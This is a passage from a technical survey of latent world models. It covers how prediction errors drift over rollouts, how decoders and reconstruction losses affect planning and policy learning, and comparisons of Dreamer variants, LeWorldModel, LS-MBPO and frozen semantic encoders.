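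| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

L has little effect on the drift limit over five steps but changes it sixfold over 20. The formula describes the worst case, and in practice errors in different directions partly cancel. Cui and colleagues derive a limit on planning regret that grows in proportion to the length of the plan, as the drift limit does when L is 1.

The latent prediction loss trains the predictor to reduce ε but does not measure L. Cheung and He found that planning success soon stopped following one-step accuracy. They also measured an average version of ε, the distance between predicted and encoded next codes, which fell from 1.123 to 0.768 on Push-T over five further epochs of training. If the codes have the spread that SIGReg aims for, two unrelated codes are about 19.6 apart, so the error fell from about 6% of that distance to 4%. In Two-Room, the error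 started at 3.439, or about 18% of that distance.

The size of a single latent error is only weakly related to its physical consequences. Across 15 Push-T checkpoints, the average latent error had a correlation of 0.85 with the physical error that the predictor added, but across individual transitions the correlation was 0.012.

### Predictors that merge different states

A small L lowers the formula's error bound, but a predictor that shrinks the differences between codes can erase the information it is supposed to carry forward. Suppose the true code of a swinging pendulum moves around a circle of radius 1, and a predictor turns each code by the right angle but also shrinks it by 1%. Then ε = 0.01 and L = 0.99. After 50 steps the code has shrunk to about 0.6 of its original length, and the error is about 0.4, which equals the formula's bound. Every rollout eventually approaches the centre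 of the circle, whatever angle it started from.

*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) points out that such shrinkage is hard to notice during training. Codes that shrink by 1% per step still keep 92% of their length after an eight-step training clip. SIGReg does not prevent the shrinkage, because it acts on the encoder's output and not on rollouts.

They tested three predictors with the same encoder on five simulated physical systems. Two were ordinary networks, one of them LeWorldModel's transformer. The third, LeHami, follows the equations of Hamiltonian mechanics, so it can't reduce the total volume that a set of codes occupies. For rollouts from different starting images, they divided the distance between the predicted codes by the distance between the codes of the true images. A ratio below 1 means the rollouts are merging.

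| Predictor | Pendulum, 30 steps | Mass on a spring, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| LeWorldModel's transformer | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| LeHami | 1.03 | 1.10 |

On the spring, shrinkage accounted for about 80% of the ordinary networks' error in position. On the other systems, most of their error came from predictions that no longer followed the true state. This also happened on the pendulum to LeWorldModel with its own encoder, whose predicted codes kept the right spread but no longer followed the angle. The spread of a rollout is therefore useful for detecting merging but not for checking accuracy.

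After 30 steps of the pendulum, LeHami's angle error was 0.46 radians, compared with 1.07 for the transformer and 1.20 for always guessing the average. The ordinary networks were more accurate at ten steps on two of the five systems, and LeHami did not plan better than LeWorldModel. Preserving volume also doesn't suit every environment. Heavy friction brings different motions to the same end state, which a predictor that can't shrink volume can't model.

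### Codes that no image has

The factor L has to hold for predicted codes as well as encoded ones, and a predicted code may not correspond to any image. In the pendulum example, an error along the circle produces the code of a different angle, while an error towards the centre produces a code that the encoder never returns. The one-step loss trains the predictor only on encoded codes, so its output on other codes depends on how the network extrapolates, and L may be much larger there even if the training loss is tiny. Probes, decoders and learned costs fitted to encoded codes also have to extrapolate when applied to these other codes.

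*MEND* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong prediction, which it calls latent hallucinations: states that no action could reach from the current state, and states that are reachable, but not with the action taken. A check that only tests whether a predicted latent resembles the encoder's outputs would miss many errors of the second kind.

Planning makes such errors more likely to matter, because a search through thousands of rollouts favours those whose errors happen to bring the last predicted latent close to the goal. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, saw signs of this when they added a second predictor to a frozen LeWorldModel. This predictor goes from one waypoint to the next, given a short code for the whole block of actions between them. A planner searches over these action codes and passes the first predicted waypoint to the ordinary planner as a subgoal.

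In two-jump rollouts on Push-T, the squared error was 0.081 at the first waypoint and 0.216 at the second when the action codes came from recordings. When the search chose the action codes, the error was 0.347 at the first waypoint and 0.011 at the second. The search had matched the end point closely through an unlikely midpoint. A different route to the goal could legitimately have a different midpoint, so the 0.347 alone doesn't prove that the prediction was bad. But for goals 50 time steps away, the agent succeeded in 73.3% of trials when its subgoals were the codes of real future images, and in 38.7% when the search produced them. Restricting the search to action codes close to recorded ones raised its success rate to 48.7%.

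### Where a decoder acts on a rollout

A reconstruction loss on encoded codes can affect a rollout only indirectly, by changing the encoder. The generative loss reaches one step ahead. To train on drifted codes, the loss has to decode the rollout itself:

‖g(ẑ_k) − o_k‖², averaged over k

Hafner and colleagues thought this option required too much computation for PlaNet. Shah and Shrestha (2026) measured its effect in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, using the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaotic motion, with observations of 64 numbers and codes of 32. Their baseline already had a reconstruction loss, a one-step generative loss and a latent loss over rollouts of 128 steps. They changed only the training loss, adding a penalty for errors in the decoded rollouts.

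The score was the time until the error of the decoded forecast reached half the normal variation of the system. The new loss raised it from 3.87 to 6.97 time units, or from about 39 steps to 70. The score improved in all ten configurations specified in advance, by factors of 1.71 to 2.50. The new loss added no parameters and increased training time by 5–10%. Chaos is unlikely to have limited either model, because small differences in this system take about 23 time units on average to grow by a factor of 2.7.

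Only part of the gain from the new loss came from less drift. Shah and Shrestha measured the distance between each predicted code and the code of the true state, as a fraction of the distance between unrelated states. After 3.9 time units it was 0.39 for the baseline and 0.33 with the new loss, and both later approached 1. But at the same distance of 0.3, the decoded error was 0.38 for the baseline and 0.28 with the new loss, because the decoder had also improved. The decoder's improvement doesn't help a planner that compares codes without decoding them.

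The benefit also increased with the size of the code. As the code grew from 16 to 48 numbers, the baseline's score fell from 3.00 to 2.27, while the score with decoded rollouts rose from 4.20 to 5.67. Shah and Shrestha suggest that with a larger code, rollouts can drift in more directions that the decoder was not trained on. The evidence comes from one physical system, on which a model without a latent code forecast equally well. In two simple control tasks, most of the advantage disappeared once both versions had the same number of training updates.

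*EO-JEPA* (Abuhani, Abouelhadid and colleagues, 2026) forecasts satellite images from weather data. Abuhani and colleagues first train the predictor on codes from frozen encoders, then freeze the predictor and tune the decoder on its rollouts. This can improve the images, but it doesn't change the predicted codes.

A decoder can also take part in the rollout. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a small decoder estimates the robot's joint and gripper state from each predicted code. Training compares these estimates with the recorded state at every step of a rollout. During imagined rollouts, the robot's policy receives the estimates as part of its input, so a decoding error can change the next action.

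### Clear pictures of wrong codes

A decoder trained on the encoder's codes learns to draw images like those in its training data, and it may keep doing so when the code is wrong. In the pendulum example, it could draw a sharp picture for a code halfway to the centre of the circle, and it would also draw one for a code at the wrong angle. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) therefore treats the encoder, the predictor and the decoder as separate sources of plausible but false images.

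*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a likely case. In its task, a robot has to lift one block among irrelevant ones. When a decoder fitted after training turned the rollouts into pictures, the irrelevant blocks were either missing or in the wrong place. Linear probes also suggested that the latents held little information about these blocks, so the paper attributes the misplaced ones to the decoder, which draws them because such scenes usually contain them.

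Errors in a decoded picture are ambiguous for the same reason. In the same paper's Push-T rollouts, the block's rotation was blurry, but it was equally blurry in pictures decoded from encoded real images, so drift can't be the main cause. LeWorldModel's decoded rollouts on OGBench-Cube kept the layout of the scene but lost the gripper's angle, and they need the same comparison. The probes that Maes and colleagues fitted could hardly recover the gripper's yaw even from encoded images, so the error in the later pictures probably comes from information missing in the latents at least as much as from prediction.

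Cheung and He measure the predictor's share of the error by subtracting their frozen probe's error on the encoded next image from its error on the predicted next code. On OGBench-Cube, this share was 0.3% of the total, so almost all the error was present before the model predicted anything. On Push-T, it was about a fifth. They did this for one step only, but the same subtraction would work at any step of a rollout.

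It also helps to test the decoder on real images before interpreting its pictures of rollouts. *LePlanner* (2026) does this for decoders of 192-number codes. In Two-Room, the typical pixel error was about 0.2% of the brightness range, and the paper takes faults in the decoded rollouts as evidence about the model. The Push-T decoder could locate the dot and the block but was not accurate enough for blur to count as evidence. Even the Two-Room test covers only codes encoded from real images, so it does not show how the decoder behaves on drifted codes.

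Decoded rollouts can still reveal large errors. *Sub-JEPA* (2026), which applies the Gaussian penalty separately to parts of the code, compares its Two-Room rollouts with LeWorldModel's. Both were accurate at first. Later, LeWorldModel's images showed the dot increasingly out of place and the scene distorted, while Sub-JEPA's stayed closer to the real images.

### Training on the model's own predictions

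Most training uses *teacher forcing*, in which the predictor always receives the codes of real images. A multi-step latent loss gives it its own predictions instead:

Σ_k ‖ẑ_k − h(o_k)‖²

PlaNet's version, *latent overshooting*, uses a KL term to compare probability distributions several steps ahead. Hafner and colleagues found that it helped some models, although their final agent did not need it. TD-MPC, an agent that Hansen, Wang and Su introduced in 2022, has no decoder. Its consistency loss compares a short rollout with codes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and gives later steps less weight. TD-MPC also applies reward and value losses to the same rollout.

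Recent JEPAs use short rollouts. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) adds a two-step loss to teacher forcing for its robot model. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared losses over one, two, three and six steps with a frozen encoder. Two steps worked best for simulated navigation and six for manipulation with a real robot. To save computation, they send the gradient only through the last prediction of each rollout.

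EO-JEPA trains on longer chains of predictions with less computation by running all time steps in parallel. The first pass uses codes encoded from the images. Each later pass keeps the codes for the starting images and replaces the rest with the previous pass's predictions, so after four passes a prediction may rest on three earlier ones. Abuhani and colleagues call this training essential for long forecasts. On 700-day forecasts, EO-JEPA scored 4.4 points higher than the best earlier learned model, but slightly lower than a forecast that nothing changes.

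A rollout loss does not always help. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) tested one for a small network added to a frozen world model. Removing the loss lowered success on Push-T from 44% to 33%, but on OGBench-Cube success rose from 69% to 71%, which is within the variation between runs.

If the encoder is trainable, a longer rollout loss also changes which features are worth encoding. The gain from encoding a feature with step-to-step correlation r is r² at one step and r^(2k) at k steps. For the object in the earlier example, with r = 0.95, the gain falls from 0.90 at one step to 0.13 at 20 steps, while the gain for a fixed background stays at 1. Multi-step latent losses can therefore reduce drift while favoring slow features more strongly. Decoding the rollout does not remove this effect, because the same factor multiplies the gain in pixels.

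A method that takes less compute is to add noise to the predictor's input, which trains it to recover from small errors. *FeelWorld* (2026), a robot model that combines vision and touch, adds Gaussian noise to its own predictions before feeding them back. Some video models use a related method, diffusion forcing, which corrupts earlier frames by varying amounts during training. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compared diffusion forcing with teacher forcing over five-minute rollouts. Image quality collapsed under teacher forcing but stayed level under diffusion forcing. Quality was measured with gFID, which compares the general statistics of generated and real images, so the result shows that the frames stayed realistic but not that they matched what would have followed the players' actions.

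### What the KL term controls

Dreamer's KL term penalizes differences between predicted codes and encoded ones. During training, the memory that feeds the predictor comes from encoded codes, so each prediction is only one step away from a real image. The term therefore controls the probabilistic counterpart of ε, but it is never computed on a rollout.

Errors in probabilities, though, add up without a factor L. If the average divergence at each step is at most δ, then for a fixed sequence of actions the divergence between real and imagined sequences of k codes is at most kδ. This follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. But δ may be large. DreamerV3 stops reducing the divergence below one nat per step, so after ten steps the bound is ten nats, enough for two distributions to have almost nothing in common. Actual rollouts may be far better than this, because part of each nat is information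 no predictor could have had, such as which way an unstable block falls.

### Fresh observations and longer jumps

Replanning limits the damage from drift without improving the predictor. Each new image gives a correct starting code and resets e₀ to zero, so an agent that replans after every action never relies on a long prediction to estimate its current state. But it still selects each action by scoring the end of a full rollout, so both drift and the scoring mismatch that Vesessook and Yang found can lead to a bad choice.

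Caselli and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T fell from 94.0% for goals 25 time steps away to 52.7% for 50 and 18.0% for 75, even after they tuned the planner for each distance. Drift is only one possible cause, since the search is also harder and latent distances are less informative when the goal is far away.

Replanning more often can lower the success rate. In one system that uses waypoints, the agent reached goals 50 steps away 64.0% of the time when it chose all the waypoints at the start, compared with 48.7% when it kept choosing new ones. For goals 75 steps away, replanning did better, with 32.7% success against 22.0% for fixed waypoints. An agent with a fixed plan avoids switching between routes but cannot correct a bad waypoint, and bad waypoints are probably more common in longer plans.

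Another option is to take fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares 16 short predictions with one jump of two seconds, on recordings of real robots. The short predictions were more accurate up to one second ahead, and the single jump was beyond 1.5 seconds. The recursion explains this change. With L = 1.1, 16 steps can multiply the one-step error by 36, so a single jump can be much less accurate than one short step and still be more accurate than 16 of them in sequence.

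Adding such jumps to DINO-WM raised success on Push-T from 55% to 78% for goals 50 steps away, and from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away. The jumps also shorten the search, so these gains do not measure the effect of drift alone. In Caselli and colleagues' system, jumps without a restricted search made LeWorldModel perform worse at both distances.

### When the encoder moves during training

All these measurements compare codes from one finished encoder. While the encoder is still training, an image's code can change, which causes problems for any network fitted to the older codes, such as a value function or a policy.

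Suppose a value function V returns the first number of a two-number code. Image A has the code (1, 0) and image B has the code (0, 1), so V prefers A. If further training turns all codes clockwise by 90 degrees, A becomes (0, −1) and B becomes (1, 0). V now prefers B, although neither image has changed. In general, if V stretches differences by at most L_V, its error from this movement is at most

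L_V‖h_new(o) − h_old(o)‖

The prediction loss and SIGReg do not fix the orientation of the latent codes. If the codes rotate during training, the predictor can adapt, and SIGReg is unchanged by rotation. A reconstruction loss doesn't prevent rotation either, since the decoder can learn to undo it, but it does discourage sudden rotations because pixel errors rise until the decoder adapts. Taking the predictor's targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder discourages sudden rotations in the same way.

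The surest way to keep the code from changing is to finish training the encoder first. Ha and Schmidhuber did this before training their controller, and DINO-WM and EO-JEPA use frozen encoders. A frozen encoder cannot learn from situations that the agent meets later. Dreamer keeps training its encoder but stores images instead of relying on old codes. It encodes the images again with the current encoder whenever it trains the value function and the policy, so both adapt as the code changes. An agent that stored only codes to save memory could not re-encode its past observations.

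LeWorldModel's planner avoids the problem because it encodes the current image and the goal with the same finished encoder and has no fitted parts. A learned cost or a probe would need refitting if the encoder were trained further. To test whether refitting is enough, one can encode the same images with the old and new encoders and find the rotation that best aligns the two sets of codes. If they match closely after the rotation, the code has kept its content and only V needs to be retrained. If they don't, the encoder may have lost something V depended on, although a more complicated change of coordinates could also cause the mismatch.

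## Experiments that add or remove the decoder

Researchers can test what a reconstruction loss does for an agent by training the same agent with and without it. The few published tests disagree. LeWorldModel became less reliable at pushing a block when a decoder was added to its training, but a robot policy learned less from a similar world model without a decoder. Dreamer depends heavily on its decoder, yet three agents introduced in March 2026 that use another loss in its place matched or beat the original Dreamer in most of their tests.

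### Two similar models with opposite results

Maes and colleagues added a decoder to LeWorldModel and trained it along with the encoder and the predictor. Success on Push-T fell from 96.0 ± 2.8% to 86.0 ± 7.5%. They suspect that irrelevant visual detail in the code caused the drop.

The ten-point gap amounts to five of the 50 test problems. The figure for the model without a decoder comes from three training runs. If the other figure does too, the standard error of the difference is just under five points, or about half the gap. With so few runs, chance could well produce a gap that large. Other settings, such as the predictor's size and dropout, mattered as much. Raising dropout from 10% to 20% lowered success to 85.3%. The default settings suit the model without a decoder, and a model with one might do best with different settings. Maes and colleagues do not report the weight of the reconstruction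 loss or whether the decoder worked from encoded or predicted codes.

Their explanation also fits Push-T poorly, because the table never changes and there is little to encode except the dot and the block. The reconstruction loss may instead have changed the distances between codes, which would cause planning errors even if the code contained nothing irrelevant. Probes and distance measurements on both encoders could distinguish these possibilities, but the published probes cover only the version without a decoder.

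*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* reports the opposite result with a system called LS-MBPO. The system starts from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The VLA stays frozen and proposes 50 actions at a time. A small second policy, trained on imagined rollouts in a latent world model, corrects these actions in groups of five.

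Like LeWorldModel, that world model uses latent prediction and SIGReg, but it computes the latent loss over rollouts, and a decoder must generate the camera images from every predicted code. The image loss is therefore a generative loss over several steps. On LIBERO Long, a set of long manipulation tasks, the VLA alone succeeded in 52.0% of trials and the full system in 71.2%. When the researchers removed the image loss, the policy improved less. They show the size of the difference only in a bar chart and do not give the number of training runs.

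The decoder helped through its gradients rather than its pictures. In a separate test, the system decoded the predicted code after every five actions and showed the picture to the VLA, which then proposed new actions. This worked less well than continuing to correct the original 50 actions. Errors in the pictures probably caused some of the drop in performance, and the original proposal may already have been a good guide.

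LS-MBPO acknowledges LeWorldModel's result and suggests that planning and policies need different things from the code. It argues that planning often benefits from a compact code without unnecessary visual detail, while a policy may need richer information about the scene because it has to choose actions and estimate values from the code. The paper does not test this explanation. The two experiments also differ in their tasks, their cameras and the number of steps the latent loss covers, so many other explanations are possible.

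### What Dreamer learns from images and rewards

Hafner and colleagues tested the role of reconstruction in all three versions of Dreamer. In the first version, reconstructing images worked best on most tasks, a contrastive loss solved about half of the tasks, and predicting rewards alone was not enough. For DreamerV2, they stopped the gradients of either the image loss or the reward loss from shaping the code. Scores on Atari games fell sharply without image gradients but only slightly overall without reward gradients, and some games improved in the latter case. Tests of DreamerV3 again showed that the agent relies mainly on reconstruction.

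MuZero was originally trained using only rewards, values and actions. In 2022, Anand and colleagues added self-supervised losses, including image reconstruction. These losses helped MuZero on unseen levels of procedurally generated games, but helped less consistently on new robot tasks.

Removing a decoder without replacing it shows that the agent needs some training signal from its observations, but not that this signal has to come from pixels. The three Dreamer variants of March 2026 test whether it has to.

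### Three replacements for the decoder

All three variants keep Dreamer's memory m, its random code z, its KL terms and its reward prediction. In each, one part of the encoder turns the image alone into a feature vector e, and a second part combines e with m to produce z. The new losses use e where DreamerV3 uses the image.

Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, train a small network to predict the features of the next image from the memory. If ê is the prediction, the loss is

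−cos(ê, e)

with a stop-gradient on e. There is no slowly moving copy of the encoder. Instead, the networks that make the predictions learn at a higher rate than the encoder, which keeps them close to the best predictor for the current code. That is the condition in the theorem of Tang and colleagues on why latent prediction need not collapse.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, compare codes and features from the same time step. A linear layer maps m and z to a vector k of the same length as e. Over a batch, Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the i-th number of k and the j-th number of e. The loss, which comes from an image-recognition method called Barlow Twins, is

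Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum pushes each number in k to match its counterpart in e, and the second penalizes different numbers for carrying the same information. The weight α is 0.0005. The loss resembles reconstruction from a code, except that it uses learned features in place of pixels.

*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss but moves the target one step ahead. In its agent, NE-Dreamer, a transformer predicts the features of the next image from the history of memories, codes and actions.

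### Crafter

Crafter is a simplified version of Minecraft with rare rewards. Its score depends on how many different achievements an agent unlocks, and raising an achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% of episodes adds more than raising it from 90% to 100%. Over seven training runs of one million steps, Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2 ± 2.1%, compared with 14.5 ± 1.6% in published results for DreamerV3. Hauri and Zenke treat the two as equal, since the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). DreamerV3 earned more total reward, 11.7 ± 1.9 against 9.8 ± 0.4. Dreamer-CDP, which has no decoder, may therefore have unlocked a slightly wider range of achievements but repeated the rewarding ones less often.

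Removing feature prediction as well as the decoder lowered Dreamer's score to 3.2%. With feature prediction but no gradients from the reward loss, the score was 12.7%. With feature prediction but no KL terms, it fell to 6.3%, so matching predicted codes with encoded ones is still necessary when the model predicts features.

The result depends heavily on what replaces the decoder. MuDreamer, which learns by predicting actions and values, scored 7.3% on Crafter, and DreamerPro, which matches altered copies of the same image, scored 4.7% in earlier published tests. Hauri and Zenke attribute MuDreamer's low score to how little an action reveals about what happens in Crafter. Comparing DreamerV3 with either agent would have made reconstruction seem essential. Changing which past experiences Dreamer replays had a larger effect than replacing its decoder with feature prediction, and raised the published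 score to 19.4%.

### Small objects

Morihira and colleagues tested R2-Dreamer on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies have to balance, walk or reach, and on 50 manipulation tasks from Meta-World. With five training runs per task, R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on average. Dreamer with neither a decoder nor a substitute for it did much worse on the control tasks. Training for a million steps on one graphics card took 4.4 hours without a decoder, compared with 7.0 hours for the same code with a decoder.

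The researchers then made five of the control tasks harder to see. They shrank the reaching target to a third of its original size, the ball for the cup to a twelfth, and the balancing pole to a twentieth of its width. A target a third as wide covers about a ninth as many pixels, so it has about a ninth of the influence on a pixel loss, although the task's goal and the body's movements stay the same. On these tasks, R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3 and all the other agents. When the researchers covered parts of the image to see what the policies relied on, R2-Dreamer's policy responded mainly to the small target, while the other agents' policies responded to wider areas.

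The comparisons used the official implementation of DreamerV3, so R2-Dreamer and DreamerV3 ran on different code. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because the two implementations performed about equally on the ordinary tasks and the gap appeared when the objects were smaller.

Replacing reconstruction did not help by itself. DreamerPro also has no decoder, but it depends on randomly shifting the image by a few pixels. Adding these shifts to R2-Dreamer made almost no difference on ordinary tasks and substantially lowered its scores on tasks with small objects, probably because the shifts blur the positions the agent needs to know.

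### Memory

Bredis and colleagues compared world models on four tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional worlds seen in the first person. In these tasks, an agent moves between rooms and has to remember what it has seen. The researchers gave every model 12 million parameters and 50 million steps of experience, trained each one five times, and used the same code for all of them. NE-Dreamer scored far higher than DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro on the DeepMind Lab tasks and roughly matched them on the DeepMind Control Suite.

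The comparison shows that an agent can learn these tasks without a decoder, but the lack of a decoder probably doesn't explain NE-Dreamer's advantage. R2-Dreamer also has no decoder, and it did poorly. When Bredis and colleagues made NE-Dreamer predict the features of the current image instead of the next one, almost all of its advantage disappeared. Removing the transformer had a similar effect.

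The experiment compares a loss on the next step's features with a loss on the current step's pixels, so both the time step and the kind of target change. It therefore can't show whether the benefit comes from predicting ahead or from predicting features. A DreamerV3 with the same transformer and a decoder that predicts the next image would show which, and it would use the generative loss that Xing and colleagues recommend, but the comparison doesn't include one.

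Bredis and colleagues also fitted decoders to the frozen codes of three agents. Important objects stayed visible over time in the images decoded from NE-Dreamer. In the images from DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, objects appeared in one frame and faded in the next, although the scene had not changed. These are a few selected sequences, but they suggest that training a code to reconstruct the current image does not ensure that it keeps an object from one step to the next. The researchers leave open whether their method would match reconstruction in tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

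### Frozen autoencoders and semantic features

Many video world models predict the codes of a frozen autoencoder, so the reconstruction loss shapes the codes but does not train the predictor. Others, such as DINO-WM, instead freeze an encoder trained without reconstructing pixels. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Bridge V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of a real robot arm.

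Nilaksh and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor, a diffusion model, on codes from six frozen encoders. VA-VAE, Cosmos and the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 are autoencoders trained mainly for reconstruction. V-JEPA 2.1 learned by predicting codes of video, Web-DINO is an adaptation of DINOv2, and SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text. The researchers call these last three semantic encoders, and they also tested compressed versions of the semantic codes. Every model had a decoder for its predicted codes, but the decoder played no part in training the encoder or the predictor.

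The first test measured planning. Given two real images one or four steps apart, the cross-entropy method searched for the actions whose predicted code best matched the second image. The error was the distance between those actions and the ones the robot had taken. In the second test, a pretrained policy called OpenVLA acted inside each world model, with only the generated images as visual input. Two vision-language models judged whether the policy completed its task in each of 160 trials per world model.

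| Frozen encoder | Numbers per image patch | Action error, 1 step | Action error, 4 steps | Policy success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 16 | 0.111 | 0.612 | 16.9 |
| VA-VAE | 32 | 0.097 | 0.543 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos | 16 | 0.112 | 0.661 | 24.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1,024 | 0.084 | 0.424 | 34.4 |
| Web-DINO | 1,024 | 0.090 | 0.474 | 21.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1,152 | 0.082 | 0.523 | 32.5 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, compressed | 96 | 0.089 | 0.548 | 36.2 |
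| Web-DINO, compressed | 96 | 0.090 | 0.531 | 30.0 |
| SigLIP 2, compressed | 96 | 0.086 | 0.537 | 33.1 |

The uncompressed semantic codes gave lower action errors than all three autoencoders at both distances. The policy results also favour semantic encoders overall, but the standard error of three to four points per model is too large to distinguish Web-DINO from Cosmos. A higher success rate is also not always more accurate, because a world model that turned failed grasps into successful ones would raise the policy's score.

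The action was easier to recover from semantic codes than from autoencoder codes, even before any prediction. When a network guessed the action from the codes of two successive real images, its guesses had a correlation with the actual action of 0.77 to 0.83 for semantic encoders and 0.51 to 0.63 for autoencoders. The autoencoders' codes can be turned back into detailed images, so they must contain much of the information about the gripper's movement. They probably just represent that movement less directly.

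Image quality gave a different ranking. With a small predictor, the VAE produced worse images than V-JEPA 2.1, with an FID of 17.4 against 6.8 (FID compares image statistics, and lower is better). With a large predictor, the VAE's FID improved to 5.4, while V-JEPA 2.1 stayed at 6.9. The gap in policy success also narrowed, but the VAE and Cosmos still had larger one-step action errors than every semantic encoder. A better predictor can therefore improve the images decoded from an autoencoder's codes without making those codes as useful for finding actions as a semantic encoder's.

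The two families also failed differently. With autoencoders, the world model sometimes added objects that weren't there or replaced existing ones, such as a basket or a towel, in pictures that otherwise looked coherent. With semantic encoders, it kept the right objects but could get the geometry wrong, such as showing a drawer that opened too little.

Nilaksh and colleagues compared existing encoders, which differ in much more than their training loss. Each image has 256 patches, which V-JEPA 2.1 represents with 262,144 numbers in total and the VAE with 4,096. The encoders also differ in architecture and training data, and the team trained one world model for each. The results are useful for choosing an encoder for a robot today, but they don't show that removing the reconstruction loss from the VAE's training would improve the VAE.

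A third design trains the encoder and the predictor together. *Denoising Predictive Coding* (Kwak, 2026) turns a video generator into a JEPA by training the encoder with the generator's own loss, the error in removing noise from future latents given past ones. On real driving and navigation recordings, this did better than a frozen representation or a predictor that gives a single future instead of a range of possible ones. A robot model trained from scratch this way on 4,500 hours of data performed comparably to recent, much larger models.

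### The results side by side

The table omits agents whose decoder was removed without a replacement. Results appear in words where the papers give curves or summaries instead of numbers.

| Model | What changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | decoder loss added | Push-T, planning | success fell from 96.0% to 86.0% |
| LS-MBPO | image loss on predicted codes removed | LIBERO Long, policy learning | policy improved less |
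| Dreamer-CDP | reconstruction replaced by prediction of the next image's features | Crafter, 7 runs | score 16.2%, DreamerV3 14.5%; reward 9.8, DreamerV3 11.7 |
| R2-Dreamer | reconstruction replaced by agreement with the current image's features | 20 control and 50 manipulation tasks, 5 runs | about equal to DreamerV3 |
| R2-Dreamer | the same | 5 tasks with small objects, 5 runs | clearly better than DreamerV3 |
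| NE-Dreamer | reconstruction replaced by a transformer that predicts the next image's features | 20 control tasks, 5 runs | about equal to DreamerV3 |
| NE-Dreamer | the same | 4 memory tasks, 5 runs | far better than DreamerV3 |
| Frozen encoders | autoencoders replaced by semantic encoders | Bridge V2, 1 model per encoder | 4-step action error 0.42–0.52 instead of 0.54–0.66 |
| Denoising Predictive Coding | frozen code replaced by one learned with the dynamics | driving and navigation | better than the frozen code |

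### Which explanations the experiments isolate

The size of the relevant object is the best-supported explanation. Morihira and colleagues changed little except that size, and the agent without a decoder then did better than the agent with one. This agrees with the theory that a pixel loss weights objects by the area they cover. But small objects are a problem for latent prediction too. LeWorldModel almost never succeeded on SLIM, Strohm and colleagues' pushing task with small objects. LeWorldModel learns without rewards, whereas rewards help train R2-Dreamer's latent code and could help it encode a tiny target. Blocking the reward gradients in R2-Dreamer on the small-object tasks would show how much of its success depends on those gradients.

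Only the Crafter experiments test the effect of rewards directly. Blocking reward gradients lowered Dreamer-CDP's score from 16.2% to 12.7%, which is still close to DreamerV3's 14.5%. On this game, then, latent prediction made up for most of what the decoder would have contributed, and rewards added less. Rewards can't explain why the LeWorldModel and LS-MBPO results conflict, because neither method uses them to train the encoder. LS-MBPO trains its success detector and policy only after the world model is finished.

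No experiment has isolated the difference between planning and policy learning. To do so, researchers could train one world model with a decoder and one without, then use both for goal-distance planning and for policy learning. The closest evidence comes from the compressed codes in the study by Nilaksh and colleagues, and it weighs against the explanation in the LS-MBPO paper. Compression raised the four-step planning error for all three semantic encoders, from 0.424 to 0.548 for V-JEPA 2.1, while policy success stayed level or improved. This evidence is indirect, though, because OpenVLA was already trained and acted on pictures, not codes.

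It seems more plausible that reconstruction adds information but also distorts latent distances. This could harm the Push-T planner, which uses those distances as they are, and help a policy, which is a trained network that can compensate for the distortion. This explanation would fit both results without assuming that planning needs less information.

The effect of a decoder may also depend on which codes it decodes. LS-MBPO applies the image loss to predicted codes throughout a rollout, so the loss trains the predictor as well as the encoder. Part of the benefit may therefore come from better rollouts rather than a richer code. Rollout quality clearly affects LS-MBPO, since replacing its rollout training with one-step latent prediction, while keeping the image loss, lowered policy success from 71.2% to 61.4%. A version that decodes only the codes the encoder produces from images would separate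 the two effects.

There is little evidence on how visual clutter affects these models. Hauri and Zenke describe earlier results in which MuDreamer matched Dreamer on ordinary control tasks and outperformed it when the backgrounds were natural scenes. This is a good test because it changes the background but keeps the tasks the same. However, MuDreamer's poor score on Crafter suggests that its substitute for reconstruction does not suit every environment. Morihira and colleagues expect R2-Dreamer to cope well with moving backgrounds but leave testing this to later work.

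In the Bridge V2 study, adding distracting objects lowered policy success by 6 to 10 points with autoencoders, 3 to 4 points with uncompressed semantic codes, and 4 to 9 points with compressed semantic codes. The differences between these drops are small compared with the uncertainty of each estimate. The larger drop with compressed codes than with uncompressed ones also suggests that the training loss is not the only cause of the differences.

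None of these decoder comparisons reports results for several weights on the reconstruction loss, so a badly chosen weight could account for LeWorldModel's drop. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) shows how much the choice of loss weight can matter in a video model with a DINOv2 encoder. Adding a latent prediction loss with a weight of 0.1 improved every measure of the generated video. Raising the weight to 0.7 reduced the latent error from 0.156 to 0.026 but worsened the FID from 7.5 to 22.8. An experimenter who had tried only the higher weight could have concluded that latent prediction harms image quality.

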